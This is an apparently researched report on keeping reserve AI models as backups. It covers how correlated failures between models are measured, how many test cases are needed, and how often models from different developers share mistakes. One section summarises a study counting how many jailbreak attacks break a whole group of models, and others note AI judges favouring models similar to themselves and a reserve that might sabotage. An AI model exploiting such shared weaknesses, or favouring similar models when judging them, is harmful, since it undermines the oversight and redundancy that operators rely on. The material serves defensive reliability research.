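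A more basic limitation of the effective number, when applied to a reserve, is that it depends only on how models fail in pairs. Imagine three models and four equally common cases. Each model fails on two of the cases, and any two models share exactly one failure, so every pair has an error correlation of zero. If all the pairs share the same case, all three models fail on a quarter of the work, and an operator with one active model and two reserves has no working model for it. If each pair shares a different case, at least one model always works. The pairwise correlations, and therefore the effective number, are the same in both situations.

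Real models also fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, so switching between them could not have helped on those problems. A standard statistical method predicted only 2.3% from the correlations between pairs. The count is small, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction. The gap grows with the number of models, so it should be smaller for a reserve of two or three.

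### Detecting the failure and switching

So far we have assumed that operators notice every failure and switch to the reserve at once. This is a fair simplification for the standard textbook example, a nuclear plant with two protection systems. Either system can shut down the reactor whatever the other does, so nobody has to work out which one has failed. For a model that summarises medical notes, there is no comparable action that is safe whichever model is wrong. A person or an automated check has to detect the bad summary before it does harm, and then the reserve has to start and take over the work.

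Let d be the probability that the operators detect a failure in time, s the probability that the switch then works, and c the reserve's conditional failure rate on the failures they detect. The chance that the work goes wrong becomes

P(active fails) × [1 − d × s × (1 − c)]

The table applies this to an active model that fails on 1,000 cases in a million. Each figure is the number of failures that remain per million cases.

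| Reserve's conditional failure rate | Detection and switch always work | They work 99% of the time | They work 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (independent) | 2 | 12 | 401 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 60 | 430 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 307 | 580 |

Even when detection and switching together work 99% of the time, their lapses account for 10 of the 12 failures left by an independent reserve. If they work only 60% of the time, replacing the worst reserve in the table with an independent one would prevent 179 failures, while keeping the worst reserve and making detection and switching perfect would prevent 280. In general, raising the combined success rate of detection and switching (d × s) by one percentage point prevents more failures than lowering the conditional failure rate (c) by one point whenever d × s is smaller than 1 − c. For a reserve with a conditional failure rate of 0.3, this is true when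 detection and switching work less than 70% of the time. Failures that look like normal answers could easily keep them below that level.

Correlation also makes failures harder to detect if the operators find them by comparing the two models' answers. A closely correlated reserve fails along with the active model and so hides the failure, like the second agent in the invoice example.

The switch can fail because the reserve has broken while idle. For standby equipment that develops faults at a constant rate, Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick estimate the chance of finding it broken as roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the time between tests. Suppose changes to surrounding software break the connection to a reserve model about once every 100 months. The reserve would then be unusable about 3% of the time if tested every six months, and about 0.5% of the time if tested monthly.

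Littlewood and colleagues report a 1980s experiment on a program with a second version on standby and a built-in check to decide when to use it. This arrangement avoided about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone, a figure that reflects detection, switching and the backup's own quality together. The program was conventional software and its check could apply fixed criteria, which are harder to write for the open-ended work of a language model.

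### Standby reserves and voting ensembles

A standby reserve needs only enough diversity that at least one model is correct, provided that someone knows which model to trust. A voting ensemble needs enough diversity that most of its members are correct, but it doesn't need an outside judge because the vote picks the answer.

A change that helps a reserve can therefore harm an ensemble. Suppose three models all fail on the same 10% of cases. A majority vote then also fails on 10%. Now suppose the models are retrained so that each still fails on 10%, but any two share only half their failures and the three never all fail together. Each pair then fails together on a different 5% of cases, so the majority is wrong on 15%. The vote has become worse even though the models' errors are less correlated. For a reserve with perfect detection, the change is ideal because at least one model is always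 right.

Littlewood and colleagues state that when a system needs only one working version, spreading the work over different but equally good methods always helps on average. Doing so can hurt if the system uses two-out-of-three voting.

Adding members can also make a vote worse. If 60% of the models that a method produces would fail on a case, one model fails with probability 0.6 and a majority of three with probability 0.65. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong, but the chance that all the models fail shrinks, to 0.22 for three models and 0.08 for five. Eckhardt and Lee used examples like this to show that an ensemble can have a best size, beyond which more members increase its failures. Larger ensembles do help on cases where the members usually succeed, which are most cases. In one of their examples, five versions failed about 100 times less often than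 one, though with independent failures they would have failed more than 100,000 times less often.

Unlike an ensemble, a standby reserve can take over either single cases or all the work. The formulas above describe a reserve that receives only the active model's failures. If the operators withdraw the active model altogether, as Anthropic had to do with Claude Fable 5, the reserve also gets the easy cases, and its ordinary failure rate matters again.

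Suppose the active model fails on 1 case in 1,000, and an operator has two candidates for the backup. The first fails on 1 case in 500 overall and on 30% of the cases the active model gets wrong. The second fails on 1 in 100 overall but on only 5% of those cases. The second is better for backing up single cases, since it leaves 50 double failures per million cases and the first leaves 300. But if it took over all the work on an ordinary day, it would make five times as many mistakes as the first. For a full takeover, the second becomes the better choice only when the kinds of cases the active model gets wrong exceed about 3% of the work. An attack or a crisis could raise their share above that level, but a legal order to withdraw a model would not. An operator who can afford two reserves might keep one of each.

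### What the formulas leave out

The formulas give every failure the same weight, whether it is a clumsy summary or deliberate sabotage. They therefore leave out the harm that a badly behaved reserve model could itself do, which depends on how many such models are in use.

They also describe models at a single point in time, although developers keep correcting their models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If a developer trains the active model and the reserve to resist the same list of known attacks, both will improve, but their remaining failures will come from attacks that aren't on the list.

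Every probability in this section is an average over the cases that normally arrive, but an attacker can choose which cases to send. If both models fail on only 3 ordinary cases in 10,000, an attacker who finds one of those cases can send it repeatedly. Protection against attackers therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to find an input that defeats both models, which an average failure rate predicts poorly.

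The most important omission is that conditions can change. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that cases keep coming from the same stable mixture, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that reliability measured in one environment cannot be used to predict reliability in another. The method discussed earlier produces models that fail half the time on the hardest 1% of cases. If a crisis raised the share of hard cases to 30%, a single model's failure rate would rise from 0.6% to 15%, and double failures would become 30 times as common, at 7.5% of all cases. Yet double failures would be only about 3 times as frequent as they would be if the models failed independently, down from 70 times before the crisis. Judged by that ratio alone, the backup would wrongly appear to have become more independent.

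Even this example assumes that the crisis brings more hard cases of a familiar kind. In a cascade like the one Christiano described, many cases may be of kinds no developer has tested. No one would then know how hard those cases are for either model, and a low conditional failure rate from normal times would be weak evidence about them. That rate may still be the best evidence available for choosing the reserve.

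## How can the independence of two models be measured?

To find out how well a reserve model would back up an active one, a tester can give both models the same cases and mark every answer right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 cases give this result:

| | Reserve right | Reserve wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active right | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Active wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

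The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong. Here it is 80%, but the models' accuracy explains most of that. If one model is right 90% of the time, the other is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 72% of cases and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. Two models with unrelated errors that are each right 99% of the time agree on 98%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models become more accurate, even if their errors are unrelated.

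Error consistency, a measure that vision researchers devised to compare image-recognition systems with people, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The example gives (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23, so the models show 23% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The error correlation is similar, at 0.25. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how it relates to joint failures. If the models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is their error correlation, then

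P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the first term is 2%, the rate of joint failure expected if the models were independent, and the second adds 3%, so the models fail together on 5% of cases. Since the active model fails on 10% of cases, the conditional failure rate is 50%. The reserve therefore fails on half of the cases where an operator would need it, compared with a fifth of all cases.

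A correlation of 0.25 may seem too low for such a poor backup, partly because two models with different error rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. They can fail together at most as often as the better model fails, which is 10% here, and this limits the correlation to 0.67. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide the correlation by its highest possible value, which gives 0.38.

Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint failures. Suppose a second candidate for the reserve has an error correlation of only 0.15 with the active model but fails on 40% of cases. Both models then fail on about 6.2% of cases, so the second candidate is a worse backup than the first.

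Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation, but this share was slightly higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a tester learns much more by measuring a pair than by checking whether its members come from different families.

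### Counting the same mistake

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that separates the two situations, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). They designed it mainly for multiple-choice questions, on which a language model gives each option a probability. For each option, CAPA multiplies one model's probability by the other's, and then adds up the products:

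observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

This is how often the models would agree if each chose its answers at random according to its own probabilities. For the chance level, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the right option, and each question has k options, then

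chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA then has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

Comparing models' probabilities instead of their top answers avoids some misleading comparisons. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, although the models are almost identical. In a second pair, one model gives 99% and 1%, and the other gives 51% and 49%. These models share a top answer but differ greatly in confidence. Counting top answers gives an agreement of 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, while multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products gives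 about 0.50 and 0.51.

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, but a tester can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and still separate identical mistakes from different ones. If the 1,000 cases in the table were four-option questions, CAPA would be about 0.27 if the models chose the same wrong option in all 50 double failures and about 0.09 if they never did, while error consistency would be 0.23 in both cases.

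A backup that gives a different wrong answer is no more useful as a replacement than one that repeats the same mistake, so the conditional failure rate remains the better guide to how well a reserve could take over. Whether the wrong answers differ does matter for detecting a failure, because comparing two models that are both wrong reveals the problem only when their answers differ.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges, models that mark other models' work. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, without being given the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though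 the Llama model scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues found that the nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 even after allowing for accuracy. This adjustment matters because the judges were fairly accurate, so models similar to them might have deserved higher marks. If a model similar to the active one marks the candidates for a reserve, it will tend to favour those that make the active model's mistakes.

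Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, another set of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy. If this trend continues, the models most able to replace the active one will also be the most likely to share its errors. But the tests cover only multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues consider comparing free-text answers, the kind most users receive, an open problem.

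### The choice of baseline

Every measure that subtracts chance agreement needs an assumption, called the null model, about how often independent models would agree. The simplest null model uses only each model's accuracy, and it can make independent models look related.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 90% chance of getting any easy question right and a 50% chance on any hard one, and neither model's result on a question affects the other's. Each is right 70% of the time, so a baseline built on accuracy alone predicts agreement on 58% of questions. But they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. The extra 8 points come entirely from the variance in difficulty between questions, which Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

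Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters for published findings. They reanalysed two collections of results, one covering 72 language models and 14,042 questions, the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. The baselines they examined included one from Goel and colleagues and one from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which reports that on one leaderboard two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

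Jo and colleagues added difficulty by means of item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It estimates an ability for each model and two numbers for each question:

P(model is right) = σ(a × ability + d)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and checks whether two models' remainders are still correlated. Once the baseline included difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

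The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, but it returned as they added models from other developers. They saw the same pattern in a controlled test with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When only the random forests were compared, any question they all got wrong looked hard, and that difficulty explained their shared errors without a shared weakness. The weakness could be detected only by including other types of model, which got some of those questions right. Jo and colleagues conclude that the strongest monocultures are the hardest to measure.

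They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. For example, the 1,000 cases in the table at the start fall into four types, one for each combination of right and wrong answers. If the baseline sets each model's chance of being right to either 0 or 1, depending on the type, then within each type neither model's result carries any information about the other's. No correlation remains to explain, even though both models still fail on the same 50 cases.

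Some baselines are still better than others. Jo and colleagues advise analysts to use theory to decide what a baseline may explain away, repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. When they did this for the larger collection, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow who had made the models and how, and didn't match accuracy or subject. They took this as evidence of some real monoculture. In the smaller collection, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the test couldn't detect the similarity.

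*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, made a similar adjustment on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, which suggests a large overlap. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. This suggests that difficulty explains most of the overlap, but the two figures are different statistics, so the gap between them does not measure how much. The data are also patchy, since only about 4% of the possible pairs among 395 models had answered enough of the same questions.

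Zinner then gave ten deployed models the same 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, models from different families still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.093). The clusters of models that failed together hardly matched the grouping by developer, so counting developers is a poor way to count independent models.

Goel and colleagues had also checked question difficulty and judged that it was not a significant confounder. But they were testing whether difficulty explains why better models make more similar mistakes, and they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Difficulty could therefore account for much of the overlap in models' mistakes without explaining why the overlap grows as models improve.

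### Should shared difficulty count?

When a model and its backup both fail because a case is hard, that failure matters as much as any other joint failure. In the earlier example, a training method produces models that fail mostly on the same hard 1% of cases. A perfect adjustment for difficulty would reduce the correlation between two such models' errors to zero, but the operator would still have no working model whenever both failed on a hard case.

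In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a language model each had to interpret the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. For the Claude models tested, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. An error model based only on the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times. Replacing the copies with different models did not remove this shared difficulty.

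Separating difficulty from other causes of shared failure matters because the remedies differ. If a scanned medical record is illegible, no language model can summarise it, and the operator should send it to a person or ask for a better scan. If models fail on a legible record because their developers used the same faulty training data, a model with different training may succeed.

The statistical adjustment can't distinguish these two records because it estimates difficulty from the tested models' results. If all the models fail on both records, both look equally hard. A correlation near zero after the adjustment is therefore compatible with a flaw that every tested model shares, which is the kind a reserve should avoid. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this by letting the difficulty of each case depend on the development method. To find such differences, a tester would have to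 include people or unusually trained models in the comparison.

The unadjusted figures depend on the mix of cases, and benchmark designers often prefer hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish between good models. A conditional failure rate from such a benchmark may therefore be quite different from the rate in a hospital or a bank. An operator should measure the rate on cases that resemble the actual work, and can then use the adjustment to investigate why the models failed together.

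### Measuring without an answer key

In real use, operators often don't know the right answers, so they can't fill in a table like the one at the start. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this by asking models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must have made a mistake, and if two models each accept both, they must have made the same mistake. The tester can tell this without knowing which claim is true.

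Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves, which lets the tester be sure of at least 6 shared errors. The tester can't detect the other 4 this way, because in each of them at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is as consistent as the right answer.

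In tests on text answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It works worst on the most consistent models, which seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong. An operator can use it to show that two models share errors, but not to rule out shared errors.

Tieman and Markou avoid the need for right answers by looking at how models write. They reason that models which produce text in similar ways will tend to fail in similar ways, so ordinary chat responses might reveal which models share mistakes. To compare the responses they use a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than it needs for each separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and xy the two texts joined together. The normalised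 compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the two together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. If x and y shared no patterns, the two together would take about 900 bytes and the distance would be about 1.

This distance also depends on the length of the responses and the characters they contain, which are weak evidence of how a model works. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffle the bytes of every response at random 20 times and compute the distances between the shuffled versions. They then use regression to remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances predict. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the text. They average it over 100 open-ended prompts to get a diversity score for each of the 703 possible pairs among 38 models.

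On all ten benchmarks tested, pairs of models with more diverse chat responses tended to choose the same wrong answer less often. After adjustment for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the responses, the mean partial association between the score and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122), on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a modest association, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank.

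The strength of the association also depends on how it is measured. With two better methods of comparing meaning, it weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. It strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.34 when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies, leaving only what was particular to the pair. It was weaker with simpler compression programs, such as gzip. The score may help a developer decide which pairs to test properly, but the association is too weak for the score to replace those tests.

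Tieman and Markou also scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and picked the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for groups of similar ability. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

These results support using the method for voting ensembles more than for standby reserves, which need at least one model to be right. The selected groups had only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong. The benchmarks also consist of questions with definite answers, and Tieman and Markou leave it to future work to test whether the score predicts joint failures of agents that use tools and act on one another's output.

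### Counting attacks

How models fail on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to how they fail under attack. In one of Zinner's stress tests, severe conflicts between instructions multiplied joint failures by about 4.3. An attacker can look for such weaknesses, so it helps to measure them directly.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different attacks it takes to break a group of models. For a given harmful request, an attack is a changed version of the request that gets a model to comply. Their measure is

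systemic adversarial robustness = (fewest attacks that together break the chosen share of models) / (number of models)

The score is 0.1 if one attack breaks all ten models in a group, and 1 if each model needs its own attack. The usual measures don't capture this difference. If an attacker can break every model, the success rate is 100% whether that takes one prompt or ten.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approximate it. Their program searches for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it has broken the required share. The result is an upper bound because a better search might find a smaller set, so a high score may mean only that the search was weak.

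In a first test with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, groups with more varied designs and training scored higher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then studied distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They trained eight language models from five developers on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the average number of attacks needed to break the whole group fell from 5.4 to 4.1. Further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 3.8. In a smaller group of six models, mostly from one developer, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

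Testing each model separately would have understated the loss of robustness in a group of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The robustness of individual models fell by 5.3%, while that of the group, measured by the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group, fell by 15%.

With one active model and one reserve, the score for breaking both is 0.5 if a single attack works on both models and 1 otherwise. An average of 0.8 over many requests would mean that the search found a common attack for 40% of them. For those requests, switching to the reserve would not stop an attacker who already had that attack. For the rest, the attacker would need to find a new attack, which takes time but may not be hard.

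The test gives the attacker an advantage because the program can optimise its attacks against every model in the group, whereas in a real emergency an outsider would have no access to a reserve that its operators had kept private. The score for a private reserve therefore applies to a case where someone has stolen the model or had time to study it in use.

### How many cases are enough?

A good backup should rarely fail together with the active model, and rare events take many trials to measure. If joint failures have a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a joint failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that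 seeing no events does not show that a treatment is safe, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

In the earlier example, an active model and an independent reserve fail together on 2 cases in a million. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need about 1.5 million cases without a joint failure. Ruling out the much higher rate of 300 in a million would take about 10,000 such cases. One joint failure among the n cases raises the upper bound on the joint failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The cases must also be independent of one another, so a thousand slightly reworded versions of the same question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

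A tester can save effort by running the reserve only on the active model's known failures. If the reserve gets all of a sample of 100 right, it probably fails on fewer than 3% of the cases that the active model fails on. But if the active model fails on 1 case in 1,000, finding 100 failures means checking its answers to about 100,000 cases. Deliberately searching for failures is quicker, although the result then applies to the kinds of failure the search finds, which may differ from those in ordinary work.

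Measurements based on only a few failures are also imprecise. In the table at the start, the conditional failure rate of 50% is estimated from only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 40% to 60%. Error consistency has the same problem. Simulations in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) show that the uncertainty of an estimate depends on the number of cases, the models' accuracy and the true error consistency, and is greatest when the true value is about 0.5.

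Mistakes in marking can do even more damage, as they did to Chen's result that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. In the original paper, from June 2026, Chen uses β for the rate at which all the models are wrong at once. A system that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right more often than 1 − β, a limit Chen calls the co-failure ceiling.

The count of 17 joint failures was wrong. According to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), the study's companion page, an audit published in September traced 16 of them to faulty marking and one to a truncated answer. Some reference answers had a form, such as "x=5", that no model's response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330, so these problems are no longer evidence that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen's proof that pairwise correlations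 cannot determine β still holds, because it doesn't depend on the data.

The audit also removed nearly all the other joint failures. In the first release, every model missed the same 10 of 79 difficult science questions in free-response form, but most of those 10 made no sense without their multiple-choice options. On 54 well-posed questions, at least one model answered each question correctly under the main marking rule, though all the models missed the same 4 under the strictest rule. Across all the benchmarks, one joint failure remained, on a question that independent raters considered ambiguous.

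The corrected result, with no joint failures in 330 problems, still allows a joint failure rate of up to about 0.9%, or 1 problem in 110. Testing more problems would lower that upper bound only if the marking were accurate enough, because a wrong reference answer makes every model that answers correctly appear to fail at once. If 1 reference answer in 1,000 is wrong, two perfect models will appear to fail together on 1,000 problems in a million, 500 times the independent pair's rate of 2 in a million.

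## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes, and why?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, but less often than copies of one model do. Researchers disagree about how much the mistakes overlap, partly because they use different measures and baselines. They also know far more about shared wrong answers on tests than about shared alignment failures, which a reserve should also guard against.

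### Test questions and job applications

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses three sets of model answers. The first covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and the second covers 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's public Helm leaderboard. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison.

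When two models on the Helm leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate.

Some of this overlap is easily explained by shared origins. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built from the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time, and both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. A company that bought one of them as a backup for the other would have gained very little.

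The researchers then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with more overlap. For the leaderboards, the table shows how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. For the résumés, it shows the correlation between the two models' deviations from the human ratings.

| Collection | Typical pair from different companies | Added by a shared company | Added by a shared base architecture | Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate |
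|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.398 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| Helm | 0.602 | 0.022 | Not estimated | 0.135 |
| Résumés | 0.653 | 0.021 (may be zero) | Not estimated | 0.086 |

On Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or architecture raises this agreement somewhat more than that much extra accuracy does. But in all three collections, more accurate models agree more when both are wrong, even if different companies made them, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA.

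Wrong reference answers could produce part of this trend. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the reference answer is wrong on 30 of them. Models that know the right answers to those 30 will all appear to make the same mistakes. Two weak models are marked wrong on the same 300 questions, including those 30, and two strong models on the same 60, also including the 30. If each pair gives the same answer on a third of its real shared errors, the weak models will appear to agree on 40% of their shared errors and the strong models on 67%. Researchers would have to check the reference answers to tell how much of the trend is real.

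The agreement rates also don't show how often two models fail together, because they only include questions that both got wrong. Two models that gave the same answer on every shared error could still be good backups for each other if they shared very few errors. The random baseline also doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. In a reanalysis that covered the Helm questions, Jo and colleagues found that much of the excess agreement disappears once the baseline allows for difficulty.

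To see how this overlap could affect people, the study simulated a job market in which 20 firms each pick a model at random and interview the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants did not fit it.

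*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, compares 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models include commercial ones and open ones with between 1 billion and 141 billion parameters. They were measurably similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt for a single model changed some decisions. This is encouraging for a reserve, because a large pool of models usually contains at least one that decides differently, but an operator with only one reserve model benefits only if that model is one that does.

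Developers may have to make such a model on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that many tasks have numerous equally accurate solutions that give conflicting predictions about individual people. Standard training often doesn't produce that variety unless developers aim for it.

### Forecasts and markets

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability that the answer was yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

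The figure of 0.77 is less alarming than it looks, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two people who know nothing each toss a coin for each question to choose between a forecast of 30% and one of 70%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for the yes questions and the no questions would avoid this problem, and the coin-tossers' correlation would then be zero.

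Spiro's other results suggest that the models do share a weakness. All three overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their mean squared errors were about twice that of the combined forecast of Metaculus users. Adding a second or third model would do little to correct a bias they all have.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this distortion because each answer in its test is either right or wrong. Models had to pick the true answer from a pair, on questions about common misconceptions. Agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average for agents running on different models was 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of models, ten agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones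 if they share a model, and 2.2 if every pair has the lower correlation.

A single Llama agent was wrong about 30% of the time. If every model had that failure rate, these correlations would imply that a second agent on the same model would fail on about 78% of the questions the first got wrong, and an agent on a different model on about 58%. Changing the developer therefore helps noticeably, but the backup still fails on those questions nearly twice as often as it does overall.

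Begin and colleagues also let ten Llama agents bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where the price should combine what the traders know. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for one agent alone. Varying the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the correlation between different models. Assigning roles is an easy way to vary answers, but it leaves any flaw in the weights in place, so it can't replace a reserve. All the models in the cross-developer comparison were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and questions about popular misconceptions probably exaggerate the overlap in errors.

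*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares models with larger differences in capability, using simulated financial trading. Seven models traded in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap, then correlated the remainder between models. Among the 21 pairs, more capable models traded more alike, while having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour only to about half that of a single model, roughly the same reduction as averaging two independent models.

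This seems to conflict with the leaderboard results, where sharing a developer did matter, but the trading study could easily have missed such an effect. It lists two models from each of four developers, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a developer. The evidence for capability is also weaker than 21 separate comparisons would provide, because the pairs reuse the same seven models. The leftover behaviour is not necessarily a mistake either, since a trader may have good reasons to respond to recent price movements.

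In a second experiment, the models made clear mistakes. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market and gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the price strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as in a market of random traders. The share of AI trades that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

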